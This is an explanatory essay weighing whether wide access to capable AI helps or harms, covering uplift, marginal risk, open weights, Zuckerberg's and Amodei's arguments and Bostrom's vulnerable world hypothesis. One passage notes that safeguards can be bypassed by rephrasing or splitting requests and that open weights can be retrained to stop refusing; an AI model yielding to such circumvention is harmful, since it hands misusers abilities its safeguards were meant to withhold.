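# Does giving everyone capable AI do more good than harm?

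## What does it mean to say that AI amplifies everyone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as the ones behind ChatGPT write, translate, program and plan for anyone who can type a request. More than a billion people use them, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether such wide access is wise. Defenders of wide access argue that well-intentioned people far outnumber malicious ones and have more money and better institutions behind them, so society should end up richer and safer when everybody has AI. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worry that AI could enable a handful of people to cause mass death, and that this harm could outweigh all the benefits. Both sides accept that AI increases what people can do, whatever their aims.

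Suppose three people use the same model, and it makes each of them more capable by the same amount. A nurse at a rural clinic asks whether two medicines interact and catches a mistake in a prescription, so her patient avoids a dangerous bleed. A fraudster asks for forty versions of a letter from a bank in fluent Portuguese, a language he doesn't speak, and a few dozen more people lose their savings. A third man wants to kill as many strangers as he can and asks for help with a poison. The effect of helping him depends almost entirely on how close he already was to making one. He will kill people if he was close, but may still be unable to hurt anyone if he was very far away.

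In all three cases the model does what its user asks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, classes a case as misuse when the user supplies the harmful objective and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people who built or use it, is a separate danger, and the dispute over wide access is mostly not about it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues, however, that some techniques for preventing misalignment also make it easier for malicious users to make a model serve their aims.

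### A tool for any purpose

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology when it is useful for a very wide range of tasks. Electricity, for example, lights operating theatres and also runs forgers' printing presses. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) say that such a technology spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They find early evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, appears to meet all three criteria. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same criteria in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. Both papers are about productivity, and their criteria don't consider whether a technology is used for good or harm.

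The term dual-use describes that gap. A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, as the chemistry behind insecticides also yields nerve agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned, gives two examples from AI. Systems that write working code also help create malware, and systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. It is hard to prevent the harmful uses of such an ability without damaging the beneficial ones, because both often depend on the same skill.

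Agency amplification means an increase in what a person can achieve, whatever their aims. Both the nurse and the fraudster gained it from using AI that evening. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, describes agency as the ability to choose one's goals and make effective plans to reach them, and notes that tools extend it by improving how we think and widening the range of actions open to us. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) likens AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to what the political philosopher John Rawls called all-purpose means, which are goods, such as money, that help people pursue their idea of a good life, whatever it contains.

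The investor Reid Hoffman gives the hopeful version in *Don't fear AI* (2024). He uses the word "superagency" for what happens when large numbers of people get a powerful general-purpose technology and may use it as they wish. His example is the early motor car. Doctors with cars could make more house calls over a wider area, which also benefited patients who never owned a car. Counting only what each user gains therefore understates the benefit. But bank robbers could use cars as well, so the effects on other people can also be harmful. Hoffman acknowledges this, citing Isaiah Berlin's remark that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows, and he asks for some constraints on people whose freedom would harm others.

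"Amplifies everyone" also hides some unevenness. Equal access need not bring equal gains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the relation schematically as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where the left side is what the user can do with assistance, $C_{\text{user}}$ is what he could do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI, and $X$ stands for whatever external access the assisted person has. The formula is a reminder more than a theory, since it leaves the function $f_{\text{amp}}$ unspecified. Still, it explains why a model that transforms one person's work may do nothing for another who lacks the laboratory, or the basic training to tell a good answer from a bad one.

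The gains also don't simply add up, because people affect one another. When the fraudster's letters succeed, he gains agency and his victims lose some; Swarup treats feeding people false beliefs as an attack on their agency. People's aims may also change. Swarup observes that new tools allow new desires as well as new plans. Someone who never seriously considered an attack because it was plainly beyond his abilities might consider it once he could carry it out. The usual picture of a fixed number of good and bad people each getting a boost omits this change in aims.

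### How many people "everyone" is

OpenAI's company statement *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) reported more than 1 billion weekly active users for ChatGPT. By early December the count was above 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cites a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app and over a billion for Meta's assistant. These figures can't be added to OpenAI's because they count monthly rather than weekly users, and many people use more than one service.

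A different method gives a similar answer. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. It uses data from Microsoft's own software, adjusted for how common that software is and how many people are online in each country. The result was 17.8 per cent for the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), 18.8 per cent for the second. If about two-thirds of the world's 8.3 billion people are of working age, 18.8 per cent is roughly a billion people. ChatGPT alone exceeded this by December, which is a little odd, but growth since June, users outside the age range and people with two accounts could explain the difference.

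So "everyone" currently means roughly one person in seven, very unevenly spread. In the second quarter, adoption was 28.8 per cent in the global North and 16.2 per cent in the South, and it reached 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people are online and 2 billion are not. Even at this level of adoption, rare traits matter, because a trait found in one person in a million would turn up in about 1,200 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

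### Who keeps control of the model

OpenAI's figures describe hosted access, in which the model stays on its developer's servers and people use it over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse and withdraw the service, so OpenAI can close the fraudster's account if it notices his forty letters. With open weights, the developer publishes the files that make up the model, and anyone can download, run and alter them. If the fraudster ran such a model on his own computer, the developer couldn't see the letters or take the model back.

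Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, as when it declines to discuss the third man's poison. They are imperfect even on hosted models, where Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The problem is worse with open weights, because anyone who has the files can train the model to stop refusing. *Misalignment or misuse?* calls the general release of weights the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. But Bengio and colleagues also stress the value of open models to researchers and businesses, particularly those with few resources, who can adapt a model without asking permission. People who argue about "access" sometimes have different arrangements in mind, and an argument for letting a billion people use a monitored service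 does not automatically apply to publishing the weights.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with AI than with the tools otherwise available. A harmful answer from a model is little evidence of uplift if the person could have found the same answer elsewhere. To measure uplift, researchers might give two similar groups of beginners the same laboratory problem, let one group use AI and the other only a search engine, and compare the results.

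Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already allow. For example, a new open-weight model that doubles a beginner's success rate compared with a search engine provides large uplift, but its marginal risk is close to zero if another open-weight model released a month earlier does the same. Developers have an obvious reason to like marginal risk as a measure, and it is the correct one for judging a single release, given what is already available. But when it is applied to one release after another, the total danger can grow a great deal over ten models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if no single decision looked reckless at the time.

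### Somewhat better, or able for the first time

Much of AI's amplification is gradual, in that it makes people somewhat faster or better at things they already do. For example, a fraudster who could already write letters can now write more of them, and less clumsily. Threshold amplification lets a person do something they couldn't do at all before, such as make a working weapon. It can also help with legitimate work, as when a shopkeeper who cannot program uses AI to create working stock-control software.

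Small improvements can also add up to a crossing, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a project has ten steps, a beginner succeeds at each one half the time, and one failure ruins the whole. His chance of finishing is $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand. Now let AI raise his success rate to 90 per cent per step. The chance becomes $0.9^{10}$, about 35 per cent, an increase of more than 350 times. A nurse with ten separate patients who gets the same help goes from treating five of them well to treating nine, so her results do not quite double. Real projects are messier than this. Attackers can retry a failed step, and help with nine steps is worthless if the tenth needs a material nobody will sell them. (Long chains of steps are also how people develop medicines, so the arithmetic sometimes favours the benevolent.)

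*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls technology "an amplifier of intentions" and illustrates the danger with a series of weapons. One person might harm 5 people with a rock, 100 with a bomb a few centuries ago, and some 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. The series does not separate how much damage a weapon does from who can get one. No private person could build a nuclear weapon in 1945, because it took a government and an enormous industrial effort. If the pessimists are right, AI would be new in that it could bring some very destructive act within the reach of individuals. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This does not show that the models would have helped, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult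 to tell how far material obstacles stand in the way.

### Outweighing harm and stopping it

The case for wide access rests on two claims that people often treat as one. The compensation claim is that the good most users do outweighs the harm a few do. The protection claim is that well-intentioned users with the same AI can prevent or contain the harm those few attempt.

Compensation and protection can each hold without the other. Suppose AI helps doctors and nurses in one country save 10,000 lives in a year, while a poisoner uses AI to kill 50 people whom nobody could have protected. Compensation holds there even though protection fails. In a second country, AI saves 1,000 lives, and an attacker releases a disease that would have killed millions. Public-health laboratories use AI to recognise the disease within days and stop it after 3,000 deaths. Protection has worked very well, but compensation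 fails, because the country is still worse off than it would have been without AI, assuming the attacker needed AI to make the disease.

The claims need different evidence. Surveys of what people gain from AI at work or in hospital are evidence about compensation, but almost no evidence about whether anyone can stop an epidemic. Compensation also raises a moral problem that protection avoids, because the people who die are generally not the people who benefited. It also depends on the harm being limited. If one person could kill most of humanity, there might be no benefit large enough to outweigh it, and the case for wide access would have to rest on protection.

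Protection in turn depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to prevent or limit the attack. If a scam costs a penny to send and a filter stops it for a tenth of a penny, the balance favours defence. Giving both sides the same AI may change that ratio, and having mostly well-meaning users doesn't guarantee that it favours defence. Wide adoption matters more for defence, because an attacker needs only his own copy of the model, while a country's defence may depend on whether its hospitals and water companies have started using one.

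## Why might wide access favour the well-intentioned majority?

The optimistic case combines five premises from different people. Most people mean well. The institutions that protect society have more money and computing power than the people who attack it. Rivals with similar tools restrain one another. Large numbers of users find and repair faults that a small team would miss. Concentrated control of AI is itself a grave danger. This last premise matters even if protection sometimes fails, because restricting the best AI to a few companies and governments would make them very powerful.

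### Good people with better equipment

On his podcast in March 2024, Lex Fridman said that people are fundamentally good and that AI, especially open-source AI, empowers this goodness by making people smarter. His guest Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed. LeCun added that many "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, hold that view because they don't trust people or institutions to do the right thing.

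The fact that most people are good is weak evidence of safety by itself, since a single arsonist can burn down a town of 10,000. LeCun gave a better argument earlier in the interview. He said bad people will do bad things, but they won't have better technology than the good people, so it will be "my good AI against your bad AI". His example was a hostile government that builds a very persuasive AI and aims its propaganda at American voters. LeCun expects that by then every voter will have an AI assistant that handles all their contact with the digital world and discards the propaganda like spam. This defence works because the propaganda has to pass through the voter's own assistant, so it wouldn't stop a threat that doesn't, such as an airborne virus.

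LeCun also likes to compare AI with the printing press. He grants that printing brought Europe some 200 years of religious conflict, but he doubts that anyone today would call it harmful on balance. This applies the compensation claim to history, and he is surely right about printing. But benefits can compensate for harm only if a society survives to enjoy them, as Europe survived those wars and had centuries to benefit from books.

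In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter defending the release of open-weight models. As TIME reported, he argued that governments and institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors with less, as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models. Without similar access, a police force with more computers might still lose to a criminal with a newer model.

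Zuckerberg's premise is strongest where people can copy a defence easily, as they can with software. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 times as much compute as an attacker and must protect 10,000 computer systems. If every system needs its own inspection, they can give each one only a tenth of the compute that the attacker can concentrate on a single target. But if all 10,000 run the same program, the defenders can use all their compute to look for flaws in it and send everybody the repairs.

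Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that defenders have to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A virus can kill within days, he said, and getting a treatment to people can take years. With more compute, researchers might find the treatment sooner, but factories would still have to make it and nurses would have to give it to patients.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, raised a different problem, that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". An authoritarian state has more compute than either its terrorists or its dissidents, and it can use that advantage against both. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said that AI-powered attacks threaten countries with young institutions and little money far more than they threaten Silicon Valley. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher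 in Singapore, makes a similar point about Southeast Asia, where she calls access "only the baseline". Who benefits and who bears the risks will also depend on infrastructure, skills and institutions, so a well-meaning global majority is not much help to a hospital in a country that has no computer emergency team.

### Inventing faster and repairing more

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch sets out a theory of knowledge that supports the optimistic case. He holds that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. Open societies let people criticise ideas and correct mistakes, so they create knowledge faster than enemies who suppress criticism, and they can stay ahead as long as they keep inventing. On this view, a general slowdown is dangerous because it gives up open societies' one reliable advantage.

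Deutsch's argument is persuasive about rival states, which have to keep up across whole economies. It is weaker for small groups that only use what others have invented. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 didn't need to know how to build aeroplanes to use them as weapons. Similarly, someone planning an attack can download an open-weight model and benefit from an open society's research without contributing to it. The open society is still ahead in inventing defences, but it has to build and install them before the attack.

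Marc Andreessen put the case for speed more bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which his venture capital firm a16z published. He argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about and that AI can augment it, so developing and spreading AI is a "moral obligation". He regards the fear of AI as the latest in a long series of moral panics about new technology, though he allows that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes. He also accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but replies that most of those things are already crimes and that governments should use AI to catch criminals and for defence. That is reasonable for fraud, where police can arrest the culprit and a bank can sometimes return the money, but the threat of prison does less to deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

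The premise about finding faults comes from open-source software, in which programmers publish their code for anyone to inspect. The programmer Eric Raymond summed it up in the 1990s: with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Reid Hoffman, whose idea of "superagency" depends on tools spreading to whole populations, applies the premise to AI in *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato. They defend iterative deployment, in which a developer releases successive versions to the public, watches how people use them and corrects what goes wrong. They argue that millions of users will try things that no testing team would have thought of.

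LeCun made much the same argument using jet engines as an example. He told Fridman that engineers made them safe by refining the design over decades, not by discovering a general principle, and that he expects developers to refine the guardrails on AI in the same gradual way. But engineers could learn from a failed engine because even a fatal failure left other people alive to redesign it. Open weights add a further difficulty. When volunteers repair a web browser, users replace the old version with the new one, but anyone who wants dangerous advice from a published model can keep the old files.

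### The future according to Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg brought these premises together in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects that within a few years people will be using "superintelligence", by which he means AI beyond human capacity. Everyone would have a personal agent that works on its owner's goals day and night. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute by auction.

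Zuckerberg argues that safety should come from a balance of power, in which many people and organisations direct their own AI systems and check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy. He rejects the hope of building one benevolent superintelligence to look after everybody, because people want incompatible things and it would have to favour some of them over others. He therefore thinks AI agents should serve each user's aims rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

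Those boundaries matter because an agent that faithfully serves its user will also serve a fraudster unless something stops it. Zuckerberg reasons that people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals. At most, this would show that agents treat their own users well. A fraudster may be satisfied with his agent, and his victims have no say in which one he uses.

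Zuckerberg's essay has a section on misuse, so 404 Media, a technology news site, was unfair to complain that he doesn't consider that some people might not use their agents for good. He writes that people in a free society will have tools that can do harm, but that the police and the armed forces have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, he says, they will also have more compute and, in some cases, more advanced models. This goes further than his 2024 letter, which relied on everyone having similar models. He now says society must make sure that the defenders always have the greater share of power and resources.

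Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals over institutions. The two aims can coexist, since a police force can be stronger than any one citizen and still answer to all of them. But it answers to them because of courts, elections and a free press. Handing out AI models may or may not strengthen those institutions, and Zuckerberg mostly assumes that it will.

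### Two thought experiments

Imagine, Zuckerberg writes, that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when he was in the wrong. If everybody had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer and quicker than it is now, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other. He then makes the same move with computer security. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to harden every system and all of them would become safer. (A third version, about businesses, ends with a more dynamic economy.)

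The example of the lawyer depends on the court. A defendant learns of the claim before he can lose anything by it. A judge applies rules that neither party wrote, and someone who loses unjustly can appeal and perhaps get his money back. Better lawyers on both sides should then help the judge see who is right. But the two sides' lawyers may not be equally good. If Meta sells extra compute by auction, a large law firm could outbid the individual it faces in court and use a stronger agent.

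Computer security has no judge, so more depends on what attack and defence cost. Suppose that breaking into a hospital's network takes $100,000 worth of skilled work and that protecting it takes $1 million. AI then makes both jobs a hundred times cheaper, cutting the costs to $1,000 and $10,000. Both sides have the same AI, but attack is still ten times cheaper than defence. The hospital, which could never afford $1 million, can afford $10,000, but many more people can also afford the attack. Whether the hospital ends up safer depends on whether it pays for protection before someone attacks it.

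Zuckerberg's thought experiment compares a world in which one person has the technology with a world in which every system is already hardened, and it leaves out the period in between. During that period, developers have to write repairs and thousands of organisations have to install them, and each published repair shows attackers where the fault is in systems that nobody has updated yet. He expects the problem to disappear once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He points to the open-source record and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and recently used some of them to patch its own systems. The thought experiment can't settle how attackers and defenders have fared in practice.

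Zuckerberg's policy proposals do address the interval. He wants AI companies to give the government "intermediate training checkpoints", which are saved copies of a model still in training, so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished version. He even allows that the government might have some period of advantage in using advanced systems. The plan is sensible, but it makes access unequal, because defenders get the model first and everyone else has to wait, if only briefly.

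A pandemic resembles a lawsuit even less than a hacked network does, because the victims don't know about the attack until people fall ill, and the harm can't be reversed on appeal. Suppose an attacker infects ten people and cases double every three days. After 60 days there are about 10 million cases. If AI lets the authorities stop the spread ten days sooner, the total is about 1 million. But saving those ten days depends on the whole response, including making tests, delivering vaccines and persuading people to stay at home. AI might cut the design of a vaccine to an afternoon and save very little time on the rest. Giving the attacker and the health ministry the same model therefore speeds up most of the attacker's desk work but only part of the ministry's response. How much the attacker gains overall depends on how much of his work is hands-on.

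### What the essay concedes about biology

Zuckerberg seems to notice that biology is different. He calls for "additional humility" on biological and chemical risks because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He says "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. In the meantime, he wants AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models. He also wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier to control than knowledge.

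These are substantial concessions, because none of the measures relies on ordinary users checking one another with their own AI. Reducing a model's biological risks means restricting it, at least on that subject, and controls on materials would be just as useful if nobody had AI. The reassuring record covers people who didn't have today's models. It shows that few people who could have carried out such an attack wanted to, but it is much weaker evidence about people who wanted to and lacked the ability.

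In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton attacks the promise to adjust, objecting that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Waiting for the first harmful example is a reasonable way to learn if that example is a spoiled batch of chemicals and a frightened neighbour, but if it is a million deaths, the adjustment comes too late for the people it was supposed to protect. Hoffman and Beato's iterative deployment and LeCun's comparison with jet engines have the same weakness. They are good arguments about harms that come a little at a time, which may well be most of the harms AI causes.

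Zuckerberg also concedes that AI systems that improve themselves could in theory get 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. At that ratio, an organisation with one per cent of the world's compute would outweigh all the others combined, so it would no longer be reassuring that defenders have more computers. His remedy is for several companies to reach this stage at about the same time while devoting most of their compute to what their users want. He is hoping the race will turn out this way, but the companies in it would have strong reasons to act otherwise.

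### A company town

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with Zuckerberg's stated goal but disputed nearly everything about how Meta would pursue it. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel replied that power can be balanced among a system's users while control of the system itself is not. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta distributes access but keeps the power. He called this "home ownership in a company town". A commentary on the essay, Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, likewise distinguishes a personal agent supplied by a large platform from personal control over AI.

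Open weights partly answer Goertzel. On the day the essay came out, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Glimmer can run on a personal computer, out of Meta's control. But few people own the machines that the strongest models need. Yank-Jacobs' *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (2026) notes that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute.

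Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode for agents, in which not even Meta can see what a user does. This would give users some independence from the company, but it would also make it harder for Meta to notice a poisoner among them. In the same essay, he asks AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Filters that run inside the private session might reconcile these two aims, but he doesn't explain how.

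Nearly everyone in this dispute has money or a career at stake. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg has said its business doesn't depend on selling access to models. Giving models away costs Meta less than it would cost its rivals, and it puts pressure on their prices. Newton finds that the essay's policies closely match Meta's interests. The policies include faster approval for data centres, fewer limits on training data, over which Meta is fighting lawsuits, and legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's better model.

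The timing of Zuckerberg's argument has also attracted suspicion. In July 2025, PC Gamer quoted him as saying that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Mike Masnick, who shares his dislike of centralised AI, writes in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) that Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentrated power at about the time Meta's own power stopped being the main concern. Other advocates of wide access have stakes too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he joined Facebook's board in 2008. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI and joined Microsoft's board in 2017. LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company and is promoting an open-model project called Tapestry.

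Companies that keep their models closed sell access to them, and published weights let competitors copy and adapt the product. Zuckerberg suggested in 2024 that this might explain some of their warnings about open models. Andreessen has a general theory, borrowed from American Prohibition, that sincere "Baptists" campaign for a ban and "Bootleggers" who profit from it use them as cover. Anthropic might fit either description. Its head, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the company's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. A law requiring every developer to run such filters would reduce a danger Amodei has warned about for years and remove a cost disadvantage for his company. Newton tells his readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

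### The danger of keeping AI in few hands

Defenders of wide access have a strong reply to critics who call it dangerous: restricted access is dangerous too, and possibly more so. LeCun told Fridman that he sees the concentration of power through proprietary AI as a much bigger danger than everything else. He argues that if AI assistants supply most of what people read and hear, a handful of companies will decide what whole populations know. He wants many different assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. He repeated the argument in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). In it, he said that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons are "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to a fifteenth-century limit on printing. He gave little argument for the claim that these dangers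 are overstated, though the rest of the speech depends on it quite heavily.

Zuckerberg's version of the argument is about force as much as information. He writes that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded, because nothing else could then check those models. In 2024 he also argued that hostile states' spies would steal closed models anyway, so closing them would deprive universities and small businesses instead. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution was to give those states the models for free.

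Some of Meta's critics distrust the company but agree that wide access to AI can help protect people. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that shared access to open AI is important for protecting things like voting systems from AI-powered hacking. But he wants many competing suppliers, because he thinks a world that ran entirely on Meta's models would benefit only Meta, even if the models were open.

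Amodei agrees about the danger, although he is one of the best-known advocates of safeguards. After describing how a lone attacker might use AI to cause mass death, he writes that people should worry about AI as a means of seizing power, "likely substantially more so". Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. With autonomous weapons, a dictator would no longer need soldiers who might refuse, and AI could read a whole population's messages without informers.

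So the two camps disagree mainly about how to prevent concentration. Zuckerberg would spread the capability, while Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), would have independent testers examine the most powerful models and let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks. He limits this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism, since a government with this power may be tempted to misuse it.

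How much a restriction concentrates power depends on what it restricts. If a billion people can use a model for everything except growing dangerous viruses, its owner gains very little power over them, and the restriction mainly hurts biologists with legitimate questions. LeCun and Zuckerberg have good reason to be alarmed if a company keeps its best model entirely to itself or shares it only with an army, but their arguments are much weaker against a virology filter.

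## Why might a few malicious people outweigh everyone else?

People worried about lone attackers long before anyone put filters on AI models. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired magazine in April 2000. The essay grew out of a short talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), in which Joy said that the twentieth century's worst weapons were easier to control because making them often took large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. He expected the powerful technologies of the next century, which he identified as genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms), to be small and portable, so that small groups could use them. In the essay he added that none of these would need large facilities or rare raw materials,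 and warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, which he called relinquishment. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called his plan for verifying this impractical and cited "the relative failure of artificial intelligence" as a reason to doubt his forecasts about robots. AI's earlier failures were a poor guide to its later progress, but the molecular "assemblers" that Joy expected within twenty years haven't arrived. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were a better response. Amodei also rejects relinquishment, but he builds his own argument on Joy's point about extreme individuals.

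### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom made this worry more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and we can't uninvent a technology once we have it.

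Bostrom illustrates a possible black ball by changing one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would work it out anyway. The authorities might then try to confiscate all the glass, but by then people would have begun blowing up cities for ransom, for revenge or out of curiosity.

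Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states can't police their populations closely enough to reliably prevent illegal acts by individuals or small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, over 1.2 billion people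 today, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade.

Type-1 is the vulnerability in the paper that matters for individuals with AI. Some of the others involve rival states, accidents or small harms that millions of people cause together. A Type-1 vulnerability exists if some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, while the default condition lasts, what the residual does will "make civilizational devastation extremely likely". A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. That technology might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, that technology would qualify, because one such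 team would be enough.

### What the argument proves

Much of this is true by definition. A Type-1 vulnerability just is a technology that makes devastation extremely likely in the hands of the residual, so nobody can accept that one exists and deny the danger. The more substantial step goes from a small chance per person to near-certainty overall. If each of $n$ people who could carry out an attack has an independent probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is

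$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however small $p$ is, provided it isn't zero. Bostrom thinks a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting such destruction, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. Given how varied people are, that is hard to deny.

The argument assumes that a technology this destructive and this easy can be discovered, and that it will arrive before an affordable defence does. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

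In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen doubts that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen believed this for most of his life, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts still treat it as too obvious to need an argument.

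An AI model could let many people carry out an attack that only experts can carry out now. This would matter even if the attack became no more destructive and the model were not itself a black ball.

### Motive without ability

Amodei makes this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, starting from the observation that mass killing takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined character, and therefore a lot to lose. So he suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", though he supports this with examples rather than data.

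He also gives the exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who became the terrorist known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei says was beyond the abilities of even these people. Aum tried to produce Ebola and failed, although one of its members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology. (Amodei calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.)

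Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against a negative correlation. Amodei answers that if an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed at it will have great ability, whatever is true of the wider population. That is correct, but it also means that studying successful terrorists can't confirm the negative correlation.

Amodei then argues that a capable model would give the loner the virologist's ability but not the virologist's reasons for not using it. He imagines the model helping for weeks or months and working out what went wrong each time, much as a support technician might talk someone through repairing a computer.

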